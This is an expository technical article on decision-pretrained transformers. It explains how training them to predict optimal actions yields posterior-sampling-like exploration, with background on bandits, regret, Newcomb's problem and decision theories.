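# Exploration and inherited decision dispositions in transformers trained to predict optimal actions

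## Trial-and-error learning, posterior sampling and decision theories

A decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) is a neural network trained to predict the best action in a decision problem from a partial record of past actions and their results. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They generated many problems at random, computed the best action in each, and trained the network to predict it. Every training answer was therefore the right choice for someone who already knew the problem, and none was chosen to gain information. Yet when the trained network started an unfamiliar problem with an empty record and acted on its own predictions, it explored the options and narrowed them down about as well as algorithms designed for exploration. Part of the explanation is posterior sampling, an old algorithm, and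 part is how transformers use their input. Networks might also pick up other habits of choice that nobody asked for, and the origin of those habits needs explaining too. Some of them matter most when someone else is predicting what the network will do, a situation that decision theory studies.

### Bandits, Markov decision processes and regret

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn to act well from the rewards that follow its actions. Its simplest problem is the *multi-armed bandit*. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which a gambler faces a slot machine with $K$ levers, or arms. Pulling arm $k$ pays 1 with probability $\theta_k$ and 0 otherwise. The probabilities are fixed but unknown to the gambler, who can learn about an arm only by pulling it. A website choosing which of several banner ads to show each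 visitor has the same problem, with clicks as the rewards.

Each pull earns a payout and gives the gambler information about that arm. *Exploiting* means pulling the arm that looks best so far, and *exploring* means pulling another one to learn more about it. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives a two-arm example in which pure exploitation fails badly. Arm 1 always pays 1/2. Arm 2 pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing, so it is the better arm. A *greedy* player tries each arm once and then always pulls the one with the higher average. With probability 1/4, the first pull of arm 2 pays nothing, which leaves its average at 0 against 1/2 for arm 1, and the greedy player never pulls arm 2 again. Foster and Rakhlin attribute the failure to partial feedback: the greedy rule would work if the machine revealed every arm's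 payout in every round.

The usual measure of such losses is *regret*, the reward lost, summed over time, compared with always taking the best action. If arm $a$ pays $\mu_a$ on average and the best arm pays $\mu^*$, then regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right),$$

where $a_t$ is the arm pulled in round $t$. The stuck player loses 1/4 in every round for ever, so regret grows in proportion to $T$. When a method really learns, its regret grows more slowly than $T$, and the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

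In most problems an action also changes what the agent can do next. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) captures this by adding states. At each step the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. An episode ends after a set number of steps. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. Dark Room, one of the environments in which Lee and colleagues tested their network, is a ten-by-ten grid where only one hidden square gives reward, so the agent has to search before it can exploit. A bandit is an MDP with a single state and episodes of one step. A *task* is one bandit or MDP with its own fixed but hidden rewards and dynamics. The *context* is the agent's record of states, actions and rewards from that task.

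### Posterior sampling and its rivals

Suppose the agent starts with a *prior*, a list of the tasks it might be in and the probability of each. *Posterior sampling* then repeats three steps.

1. Update: apply Bayes' rule to the context to get the current probability of each possible task. These probabilities are the *posterior*.
2. Draw one task at random from the posterior.
3. Take the action that would be best if the drawn task were the real one.

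In bandits the method goes by the name of Thompson sampling, after a 1933 proposal for dividing patients between two treatments in clinical trials. It has a simple consequence. Since the agent picks an action exactly when it draws a task in which that action is best, the chance of picking an action equals the posterior probability that the action is best:

$$P(a_t = a \mid \text{context}) = P(a^* = a \mid \text{context}).$$

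Russo and colleagues give an example with three arms. The player has pulled arms 1 and 2 a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and arm 3 only five times, with two successes. Arm 1's success rate is almost certainly about 0.6 and arm 2's about 0.4. Arm 3's also looks like roughly 0.4, but five pulls leave that estimate very uncertain. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, there is still an 18% chance that arm 3's is above 0.6. A greedy player pulls arm 1 and will probably keep pulling it forever. Thompson sampling pulls arm 1 about 82% of the time and arm 3 about 18%, and almost never pulls arm 2, because arm 2 has almost no chance of being best.

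A cruder way to avoid always choosing greedily is to pull a random arm a fixed share of the time. Here, those random pulls would test the hopeless arm 2 as often as arm 3. A better method, *upper confidence bound* (UCB), adds a bonus to each arm's average so far and picks the arm with the highest total. The bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the arm has been pulled. Foster and Rakhlin describe this as adopting the most optimistic view of the world that the data allow. In this example, the bonus for arm 3 is about fourteen times the bonus for arm 1, so UCB picks arm 3 with certainty, whereas Thompson sampling picks it about one time in six. Both UCB and Thompson sampling have regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee for UCB holds whatever the true payouts are, while the one for Thompson sampling is an average over the prior.

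*(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) analyses the same idea in MDPs. At the start of each episode, the agent draws an MDP from the posterior, computes its optimal policy, and follows that policy for the whole episode. Given everything the agent has seen, the true MDP and the drawn MDP have the same probability distribution, so the best achievable reward is on average the same in both. Expected regret is therefore how much better, on average, the chosen policy performs in the drawn MDP than in the true one, and following the policy produces data that correct this error.

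Goo and Hong (2026) sharpened the guarantee in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $N$ episodes of $H$ steps, expected regret under any prior grows no faster than $\sqrt{SAH^3N}$, up to logarithmic factors and a smaller term. No algorithm can beat that rate in the worst case. The result assumes that the agent can sample from the exact posterior, which is often hard to compute in practice, and plan perfectly for the task it draws.

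Osband and colleagues point out that posterior sampling does not make the best possible use of a prior. Before each action, an ideal Bayesian agent would consider what it would learn from the result. Posterior sampling does not calculate this. It explores only because its draws vary, and they vary only while the agent is uncertain. This makes it a plausible explanation of how the DPT explores, since the DPT's training also has no term for the value of information. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes a trained DPT in the same three steps, with the posterior and the draw implicit in the network's output.

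### What a transformer does with a context

*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes how a DPT, which is a transformer, computes action probabilities in a bandit. The model encodes each past action and its reward, along with their position in the sequence, as one vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention compares every vector with the earlier ones and mixes in information from those that match, and a small network then processes each result separately. The last layer produces one score per action, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities. With an empty context, the output gives the model's action probabilities before any evidence.

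Such a system can learn in two ways. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the *weights*, the millions of numbers that determine how the network computes. In *in-context learning*, which can happen after training, the weights stay frozen but the network's behaviour changes as its context grows. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that only the hidden states, the intermediate vectors inside the network, change as it processes the input. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps updating the weights as experience comes in. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers agents that solve new tasks without these updates, and reports the hypothesis that their networks carry out some reinforcement-learning algorithm while making an ordinary prediction.

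Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, usefully restrict the term "in-context reinforcement learning" to cases where the context contains evidence about the task and that evidence improves the model's later actions. A model that merely reacts to its prompt does not qualify.

A frozen network may adapt to its context in one of two ways. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes, each of which moves among ten states. When the set was small, the network memorised the processes and used the context to identify which one had generated the sequence. This method needs little evidence but fails on processes outside the set. When the set was large enough, the network instead estimated the transition probabilities from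 the context, which also worked for processes outside the training set. A model that adapts quickly to a task may therefore only be recognising it from training.

### Newcomb's problem and two decision theories

In all of this the hidden task is what it is, whatever the agent is inclined to do. Newcomb's problem drops that assumption. The physicist William Newcomb devised it and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets it out, an agent may take either an opaque box alone or the opaque box together with a transparent one that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. If the forecast was that the agent would take only the opaque box, that box contains a million dollars, and otherwise it is empty. The agent knows all this. The payoffs in dollars are:

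| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) ranks actions by what they would bring about. It holds fixed the probability of anything the action cannot influence. The boxes are already full or empty, so taking both is always a thousand dollars better. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) ranks actions by how good an outcome one should expect on learning that one had taken them. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so EDT recommends taking one box.

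Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, reduce the dispute to a single term. Write $s$ for the hidden state (here, what is in the opaque box), $a$ for the action and $u$ for the payoff. Each theory picks the action with the highest value of

$$\text{EDT: } \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,u(s,a) \qquad\qquad \text{CDT: } \sum_s P(s)\,u(s,a).$$

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected value under EDT is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. At these stakes, the expected value of taking one box is higher whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Everitt and colleagues think similar problems are fairly common, for instance when an employer guesses whether an employee is trustworthy. They add that a predictor of an artificial agent may be able to read the agent's source code.

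Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or two. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one. Those who favour one box point out that one-boxers end up richer. Defenders of CDT reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Other cases count against EDT. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes people ill and fond of cats. Petting a kitten is evidence of infection, so EDT advises against it, even though petting harms nobody.

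*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that agents which learn the values of actions may still miss the optimal policy. These agents can settle only on "ratifiable" policies, roughly those that look best to an agent already following them.

### Decision dispositions

A *decision disposition* is a stable tendency to choose in a certain way across a class of problems, such as hedging when evidence is thin, trying untested arms, or taking one box in Newcomb's problem. An experimenter can test for one by giving a system many problems of the class, varying the details that ought not to matter, and observing its choices. Because a disposition is a fact about behaviour, a system can have one without reasoning by any decision theory. For example, a one-line program that always answers "one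 box" has a disposition to one-box.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a defender of causal decision theory can accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its forecast, and still hold that the act of one-boxing is irrational after the forecast.

Chen and colleagues define a posterior sampler in the same behavioural spirit. A transformer counts as one if there is *some* prior over hidden parameters $\theta$, and some fixed rule $\kappa$ for acting once $\theta$ is known, that together reproduce its action probabilities for every context $D$:

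$$\pi(a \mid D) = \int \kappa(a \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta.$$

The definition does not require the network to store a posterior, but it does imply regularities that an experimenter can check, and the trained models in their study failed those checks. A behavioural description that excluded nothing would be worthless. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, note that even a bottle cap can count as perfectly pursuing the goal of behaving like a bottle cap.

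### Optimiser, target and in-context algorithm

Hubinger and colleagues also separate the process that trains a system, the standard it trains towards, and the algorithm that comes out. For a DPT the *optimiser* is gradient descent, the procedure that nudges the weights a little after each batch of examples. It runs during training and then stops. The *target* is the score that gradient descent tries to improve. In a DPT it is the average of

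$$-\log M_\theta(a^* \mid s, D),$$

where $M_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $D$ the context, $s$ the current state and $a^*$ the best action in the task. A low score means that the network gave the best action a high probability. The *in-context algorithm* is the rule from past experience to next action that the finished network carries out with its weights frozen.

Arguments about these systems can easily confuse the three. A network trained by gradient descent does not necessarily run an optimiser of its own. Hubinger and colleagues treat whether it does as a question about its internal structure, which behaviour alone does not answer. The target also does not determine what the network does outside training, because its actions then depend on the rule it learned. They imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Go to the door" and "go to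 red things" earn identical scores there, so only a maze with blue doors shows which rule the agent learned.

A DPT's training objective includes neither total reward nor regret. It scores each prediction separately, on contexts the network did not gather, so the gradient does not depend on whether a guess would have led to useful information. Exploration comes from the in-context algorithm, which depends on both the weights and the rule chosen for turning the network's probabilities into actions. Lee and colleagues had the network take its most probable action when it worked from a fixed record, and sample from its probabilities when it had to collect its own data. In their bandit tests, the sampling version performed about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling.

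## Training a transformer to predict the optimal action

Lee and colleagues released the first version of their DPT paper in June 2023. Researchers had already trained transformers to imitate the recorded learning histories of reinforcement-learning algorithms, a method called *algorithm distillation* (AD). Lee and colleagues kept the supervised training but changed the *label*, which is the action the network has to predict. They replaced the recorded algorithm's next action with the best action in the task, which the algorithm may not have found yet.

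### How the training works

Each training example takes four steps to build.

1. Draw a task at random from a chosen distribution, such as bandits with five random payouts.
2. Collect a context in that task. Each entry, or *transition*, records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The actions can come from random moves, an expert's demonstrations or a learning algorithm.
3. Draw a *query state*, independently of the context. A bandit has only one state, so there is nothing to choose.
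4. Attach the label, which is the action that the optimal policy for this task takes in the query state.

The label depends only on the task, not on the context. Suppose arm 4 is the best arm and the context consists of thirty pulls of arms 1 and 2. The network cannot infer from this context that arm 4 is best, but the label is still arm 4, just as it would be if the context held hundreds of pulls of every arm. The label is therefore never an exploratory action, even when the context includes some.

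The network makes a prediction from every *prefix* of the context, that is, from its first $j$ transitions for each $j$. Write $D_j$ for that prefix and $s$ for the query state. With the other symbols as before, gradient descent minimises the average, over all examples, of

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} -\log M_\theta(a^* \mid s, D_j).$$

This is the *cross-entropy* loss. A context of 500 pulls gives 500 predictions, all scored against the same label, although the earliest are based on almost no evidence. The shortest prefix in this formula has one transition. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), which uses the DPT as a baseline, adds the empty context to the sum so that training also covers the first move.

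Lee and colleagues used a small version of GPT-2, a standard transformer design, with four layers and vectors of only 32 numbers. They put the query state before all the transitions. They did not encode the position of each transition, unlike a later study by Chen and colleagues. They also shuffled the transitions in every experiment except the one on linear bandits, since the order usually carries no information about the task. As a side effect, shuffling hides how a learner's choices changed as its experience grew.

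### Offline and online use

The trained network has two uses. In *offline* use, the network receives a fixed context that someone else collected and takes the action to which it assigns the highest probability. This tests whether it can draw sensible conclusions from that context.

In *online* use, the context starts empty. The network samples its actions, and the results go into the context at the end of each episode. A bandit episode is a single step, so the context grows with every pull, while in Dark Room it grows only after every hundred moves. The network now has to find useful evidence as well as interpret it, and poor early choices leave it with less useful evidence for later decisions.

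Online use also gives the network contexts unlike those it trained on, because its own choices now determine its contexts. The first version of the paper lists this as a source of mismatch. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that accurate predictions on another policy's contexts do not guarantee accurate predictions on the network's own. They begin training with contexts from a fixed rule and later switch to a mixture, two thirds of which come from the partly trained network itself. This improved the results in their experiments. Lee and colleagues did not do this, so their online results come from networks that had never trained on contexts they had generated themselves.

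### Five-armed bandits

For the first experiment, Lee and colleagues generated bandits with five arms. They drew each arm's average payout uniformly between 0 and 1 and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the rewards, so a single pull could easily make a poor arm look good. They used 80,000 of the 100,000 examples for training and the rest for validation. The contexts ran to 500 pulls.

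To produce each context, a program picked random frequencies for the five arms, gave extra weight to one arm chosen at random, and sampled pulls from the resulting distribution. Some contexts covered all the arms, while others consisted almost entirely of pulls of one arm. The program had no information about which arm was best and did not use the rewards. Therefore, neither the contexts nor the labels in the training data showed a player trying several arms and then settling on a good one.

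The tests used 200 new bandits from the same distribution. In the offline test, each method received a random context and chose an arm, and the score was the gap between that arm's average payout and the best arm's. The DPT had three rivals:

- The *empirical mean* rule picks the arm with the highest average in the record.
- The *lower confidence bound* (LCB) rule subtracts from each average the sort of bonus that UCB would add, which steers it away from arms with little data.
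- Thompson sampling used a Gaussian prior with the same mean and variance as the true distribution of payouts.

The DPT did clearly better than the empirical mean and LCB, and matched Thompson sampling. A few lucky pulls can make the empirical mean too high for a rarely pulled arm, and the network had apparently learned to allow for that. Its advantage over LCB is less meaningful, because LCB suits records that favour good arms and these records favoured a random one. When Lee and colleagues trained a separate model on contexts that favoured the best arm, it behaved much like LCB.

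The same network matched UCB and Thompson sampling online over runs of 500 pulls. UCB was a reasonable baseline, since Lee and colleagues had tried several bonus sizes and kept the best. But UCB starts with no knowledge of how payouts are distributed, whereas the DPT had trained on 80,000 bandits of the same kind. Five hundred pulls is also too short to establish how regret grows in the long term. Chen and colleagues later retrained the model on nearly the same bandits and found a gap between it and Thompson sampling.

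Lee and colleagues then tested the DPT on bandits whose rewards had a standard deviation of 0 or 0.5, instead of the 0.3 used in training. It performed about as well as Thompson sampling, both offline and online. It also performed strongly when each reward was either 0 or 1, a type of reward absent from its training. These changes affect how much one reward reveals about an arm, but the rest of the problem is unchanged, with five unrelated arms and a single best one.

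### Linear bandits and a source that missed the pattern

In the next experiment a learning algorithm supplied the contexts, and the trained network outperformed it. The bandits had ten arms, and each arm $a$ had two fixed features, $\phi_1(a)$ and $\phi_2(a)$, which were the same in every task. Each task had two hidden weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and the average payout of an arm was

$$\mu_a = \theta_1\phi_1(a) + \theta_2\phi_2(a).$$

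A player who knows the features can learn about every arm by pulling one. Exact averages for two arms would normally be enough to calculate the other eight. In theory, using the features reduces the growth of regret over $T$ pulls from about $\sqrt{10T}$ to about $2\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, and the reduction is larger with more arms.

The contexts came from a Thompson sampler that treated the ten arms as unrelated. Lee and colleagues ran it for 200 pulls per task and built a million examples, each labeled with the true best arm. Unlike the first training set, this one contained adaptive exploration, but it included neither the features nor any example of a player using them. The network could still learn the pattern because the same features shaped the rewards and labels in every task.

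On 200 new tasks, the DPT had much lower regret than the Thompson sampler. Its regret was close to that of LinUCB, a version of UCB that receives the features in advance. The network had evidently learned some substitute for the features and used it to explore more efficiently than the algorithm that generated its training contexts.

That algorithm supplied only part of the training data. The labels came from a calculation that used each task's true payouts, so they were far better than any the Thompson sampler could have supplied. Wang and colleagues explain that if the sampler had also provided the labels, training could at best have reproduced the sampler. The features stayed the same between training and testing, so the experiment does not show whether the network could discover new features during a task. The linear-bandit experiments of Chen and colleagues do not repeat the comparison,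 because their contexts came from a sampler that already used the linear structure.

### Dark Room

Dark Room also requires planning, because the agent has to cross the grid to reach its hidden goal. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and it gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends on the goal. An episode lasts 100 steps. Lee and colleagues used 80 of the 100 squares as training goals and held out the other 20 for testing.

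The training contexts were all random walks of 100 steps, with a thousand walks for each goal. The query states came from anywhere on the grid. The labels came from a rule that moves up or down until level with the goal, then left or right to reach it. The training data therefore contained many examples of random wandering and of the right move when the goal's location is known, but none of systematic search. No training task had its goal on any of the 20 held-out squares, though the walks did pass through them.

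In the offline test on held-out goals, the average reward in the random contexts was 1.1. Given one of these contexts, the DPT averaged 61.5. When the context included a step onto the goal, the DPT went straight there. Given an expert's context instead, it was close to optimal. AD also did well with expert contexts but did worse than the DPT with random ones.

The score of 61.5 is still well short of perfect, since an agent that goes straight to the goal earns 83 even when the goal is in the far corner. Part of the gap probably comes from random walks that never reached the goal. Such a walk rules out only the squares it visited, and in offline use the network cannot explore the rest.

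Online, the DPT started with no data from the task and had 40 episodes, or 4,000 steps, to find and exploit each held-out goal. On average it solved the tasks faster than AD. It also reached a higher final reward than RL², a recurrent network that is trained directly to maximise reward across tasks and adapts within four episodes. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, learned each task from scratch and made no significant progress in that time. PPO does learn these tasks in 100,000 steps, so the gap here mostly reflects the other methods' training on related tasks.

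A variant of the environment fixed the goal in a corner and scrambled the controls, so that "left" might move the agent up. The DPT was tested on 20 scramblings absent from its training. Given 100 recorded steps, it found the right policy every time and earned the maximum score of 83. Online, it became nearly optimal within one episode of identifying the scrambling.

Network size had little effect on the results. The amount of training data mattered more. Performance fell when Lee and colleagues cut the training set to 10,000 examples, a tenth of the original.

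### Images and joined-up paths

In Miniworld, the agent receives images instead of grid coordinates. It stands in a square room with a differently coloured box in each corner, and only one colour gives a reward. It receives a colour image of 25 by 25 pixels and the direction it is facing, and it can turn left, turn right or move forward. The training set had 60,000 contexts of 50 steps each. The labelled action was to turn towards the correct box until the agent was facing within 15 degrees of it, and then to move forward.

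The DPT solved the task offline from both random and expert records, and it learned faster online than AD and RL². The experiment had only four possible tasks, one for each colour, and all four were in the training data. It therefore shows that the method works with images, but it does not test the method on new tasks. An agent that memorised four routines and worked out which one applies would do just as well.

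Lee and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to test whether the network can combine parts of old routes into a new one. They set up a version of Dark Room with three possible goals and trained the network only on expert demonstrations for two of them. At test time, the network had to reach the third goal, again with demonstrations for the first two in its context. It found a path by combining pieces of both, which reinforcement-learning researchers call *stitching*. An agent that could only copy whole demonstrations would fail at this task. The published evidence is a plot of one such path, which shows that stitching can happen but not how often.

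### When nobody knows the best action

All these labels came from a formula or a simple rule, which many problems don't have. For such problems, Lee and colleagues suggest running a learning algorithm, even an inefficient one, on each training task until it finds the optimal action. To test a practical form of this in Dark Room, they trained a separate PPO agent for 1,000 episodes on each of the 80 training goals. They took the labels from the resulting policies and the contexts from the agents' 80,000 training episodes.

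This version performed about as well as the original DPT and still better than AD. The comparison with AD is the paper's most direct, because both methods used the same PPO data and differed in what they predicted. A second version, with PPO labels but random-walk contexts, was slightly worse in some settings.

The contexts from PPO included both the agents' poor early actions and their competent later ones. The labels came only from the end of training, after each agent had spent 100,000 steps in its task. The agents had therefore learned which actions to take from experience rather than from a formula, but the network still had no exploratory labels to copy.

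The need for such labels remains a practical drawback. *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the method requires either an oracle or a well-trained expert for every training task. To obtain the labels, the ad-hoc teamwork benchmark relabels old learning histories with the final policy's actions, as in the PPO experiment.

### From small grids to hundreds of tasks

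The 2023 experiments used tiny networks and simple environments. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026), in *Vintix II*, applied the same method to 209 training tasks, including robot control, driving, and heating and cooling buildings. Their network has 928 million weights, and its training data contain about 710 million transitions. They built the contexts by adding varying amounts of noise to the actions of skilled demonstrators, and used the actions the demonstrators would have taken without the noise as labels. They also replaced the final layer, because many of these tasks require continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, instead of a choice from a list.

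They held out another 46 tasks and gave the network a fixed record of expert demonstrations in each. In four of the ten groups of tasks, it reached between 78% and 102% of the demonstrators' performance, measured from a baseline of random play. Because these results are offline and use expert contexts, they show that the network can learn an unfamiliar task from good examples, but not that it can explore one. On the training tasks, the network also ran online from an empty context, and its scores improved from episode to episode in most groups.

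Other results are much less favourable. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the DPT on Minigrid, a collection of small grid-based puzzles. The DPT succeeded in 85% and 75% of attempts on two tasks that involve crossing lava, but in only 5% and 0% on two simpler-looking crossing tasks. It failed every attempt on two versions of a puzzle with a key and a locked door, a type missing from the training data. AD succeeded in 90% of attempts on one version and all attempts on the other.

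## Why predicting the best action produces exploration

Suppose a bandit has a safe arm that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a risky arm that gives either 1 or 0. In good tasks, which make up 30% of the training distribution, the risky arm gives 1 with probability 0.9. In bad tasks, it gives 1 with probability 0.1. Each label is chosen with the task known, so it is "risky" in every good task and "safe" in every bad one.

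At the start of a new task, the context is empty, so the network has no information about which kind of task it is in. Training included many examples with an empty context, and 30% of them were labeled "risky".

### From the loss to the posterior

Suppose the network gives the risky arm probability $p$ when the context is empty. Its average loss is then

$$-0.3\log p - 0.7\log(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.5$ the loss is 0.69. With $p = 0.01$ it is 1.39, because each "risky" label incurs a large penalty. The lowest possible loss is 0.61, at $p = 0.3$. Training therefore pushes the network to output the frequency of the label, even though each individual label is definite.

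The same holds for any input. Take a context $D$ and query state $s$, and let $q(a)$ be the share of training examples with that input whose label is $a$. The average loss on those examples splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_a q(a)\log M_\theta(a \mid s, D) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, M_\theta(\cdot \mid s, D)\big).$$

$H(q)$ is the entropy of the labels, which measures how unpredictable they are given the context. No network can change it. The other term, the relative entropy, is zero when the network's probabilities equal $q$ and positive otherwise. So the ideal network outputs $q$. Each label came from some task $\tau$ with optimal policy $\pi^*_\tau$, and grouping the labels by task gives

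$$q(a) = P(a^* = a \mid s, D) = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid D)\,\pi^*_\tau(a \mid s).$$

Usually $\pi^*_\tau(a \mid s)$ is 1 if $a$ is the best action in task $\tau$ and 0 if it isn't. The sum is then the total posterior probability of the tasks in which $a$ is best. Posterior sampling, which draws a task from the posterior and acts optimally in it, picks $a$ with the same probability. Sampling from the ideal network's output therefore gives the same distribution over actions, without the network having to draw a task. The network's prior is the mix of tasks in the training data, and it learns the Bayesian update from how label frequencies change with the context.

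The context does not need to contain rewards, because any evidence about the task is enough. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* describes networks whose contexts recorded only which of two actions or routes was preferred. After training on optimal-action labels, these networks still adapted to new tasks.

### Sampling explores and greedy choice does not

In the two-arm example, a success on the risky arm multiplies the odds of a good task by nine, and a failure divides them by nine. The ideal network's probability for the risky arm is the same as the probability that the task is good:

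| Results from the risky arm so far | Probability of choosing it next |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| One success | 0.79 |
| Two successes | 0.97 |
| One success and one failure | 0.30 |
| One failure | 0.045 |
| Two failures | 0.005 |

With sampling, the network tries the risky arm in 30% of first rounds and has a 97% chance of trying it at least once within ten rounds. In a good task, the first try usually succeeds, and the network soon plays the risky arm almost all the time. If the first try fails, the network waits about 22 rounds on average before trying again. In a bad task, failures accumulate and risky pulls become rare.

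If the same network always chooses its most probable action, it starts with the safe arm, which has probability 70%. That arm gives a reward of 0.5 in both good and bad tasks, so the result carries no information about which kind of task it is. The probability of a good task stays at 0.3, and the network chooses the safe arm in every round. In good tasks it loses 0.4 per round, so its regret grows in proportion to time. The greedy player in Foster and Rakhlin's example got stuck only after an unlucky first pull, but here greedy choice gets stuck in every good task.

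*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) identifies the condition under which greedy choice works. Roughly, playing any inferior option for long enough must reveal that it is inferior. When this holds, the problem is so easy that any algorithm that gives even minimal weight to gaining information also succeeds. The safe arm fails the condition because no number of safe pulls can show that the risky arm is better.

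So the exploration comes from both calibrated uncertainty and sampling. Calibrated means that, for example, actions the network gives probability 0.3 are best 30% of the time. If a badly calibrated network gave the risky arm 1%, sampling would still reach it, but only after 100 rounds on average. Sampling with equal probabilities regardless of the evidence would explore a lot, but it would keep playing the risky arm half the time in bad tasks. A perfectly calibrated network that always took its most probable action would not explore.

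A sampling temperature of one half is an intermediate setting. It squares the probabilities and rescales them, which cuts the first-round chance of a risky pull from 30% to 16%. The same weights can therefore produce frequent, rare or no pulls of the risky arm. We can't tell whether the network explores without specifying how its probabilities become actions, so this readout is part of the decision disposition.

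Sampling isn't always the right readout. In the first round, the safe arm earns 0.5 and the risky arm 0.34 on average, so sampling gives up some immediate reward. It does this even when too few rounds remain to use the information gained, whereas an agent maximising expected total reward would take the remaining rounds into account. Exploring has no benefit when the model has a fixed record and can't gather more data, and Lee and colleagues used the greedy readout in that case.

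### Several steps in one episode

A bandit episode has only one decision. In episodes with more steps, sampling each action separately is no longer the same as posterior sampling, which draws one task and follows its optimal policy until the episode ends.

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a long corridor with a goal at one end, equally likely to be the left or the right. A posterior sampler draws one of the two tasks, say "left", and walks all the way to that end. A network that samples afresh at every step moves left or right with equal probability and wanders near the middle. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) describes this problem in agents that update after every step, and suggests updating only after longer stretches, such as an episode.

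For their theory, Lee and colleagues fix this problem by training the network with an extra input besides the context $D$: a list $\xi$ of states and the optimal actions in them. When the trained network acts, $\xi$ contains the states it has visited in the current episode and the actions it took there. In the corridor, a first move to the left goes into $\xi$. In the training tasks, "left" is the optimal action at that point only if the goal is on the left, so the network continues left. After each episode, the list is emptied, but the rewards and transitions go into $D$ as evidence.

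The networks in their experiments did not have this extra input. Lee and colleagues call the original version a convenient approximation for MDPs. In bandits the two versions are identical, because $\xi$ is always empty when the agent makes its only choice.

### The equivalence theorem

Theorem 1 of Lee and colleagues states that, under suitable conditions, the trained network and posterior sampling behave identically. Let $\tau$ be the real task, $D$ any record from it, and $h$ a sequence of states and actions over one episode. If the posterior sampler uses the training distribution of tasks as its prior, then

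$$\Pr(h \mid \text{network}, \tau, D) = \Pr(h \mid \text{posterior sampler}, \tau, D),$$

whichever sequence $h$ one picks. The theorem is about behaviour and makes no claim about what happens inside the network. It needs four conditions:

- The network fits the training distribution exactly, giving the true conditional probability of the label for every input.
- The training distribution has sufficient *support*, meaning that every input the network might face has some chance of appearing in training.
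- The training contexts are *compliant*: the actions in them depended only on what had been observed so far, and not on hidden knowledge of the task.
- In tasks with several steps, the network has the extra input $\xi$.

Lee and colleagues' proof has two parts. The first shows that the posterior in the training data equals the one that posterior sampling computes. The probability of a context is a product of factors for its rewards, state changes and actions, and in compliant data the action factors are the same for every task, so they cancel in Bayes' rule. The second part proceeds step by step through the episode. If the model and posterior sampling have produced the same states and actions with the same probabilities so far, their probabilities for the next action also match. The environment responds to actions in the same way for both, so their probabilities for the next state match too.

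The cancellation also means that any two compliant ways of collecting contexts lead to the same ideal network, provided they cover the same contexts. It doesn't matter whether the actions came from random play, PPO or Thompson sampling. This accounts for the linear bandits, where the DPT outperformed the sampler that had supplied its contexts. The sampler's actions were only evidence, and the network was not trained to copy them. The result also helps to explain why the model trained on contexts that favoured the best arm differed from the others and behaved like LCB. Those contexts were not compliant, because building them required knowing which arm was best.

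Exact fit is the most demanding condition. In its support, Lee and colleagues cite a standard statistical bound. Suppose training picks the best-fitting function from a finite set $\mathcal{F}$ that contains the true one. With $N$ independent examples and probability at least $1-\delta$, the average squared error in the predicted probabilities is at most

$$\frac{8\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{N}.$$

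The average error over the training contexts shrinks as the data grow. But a network that collects its own data may often reach contexts that were rare in training, where the bound allows large errors.

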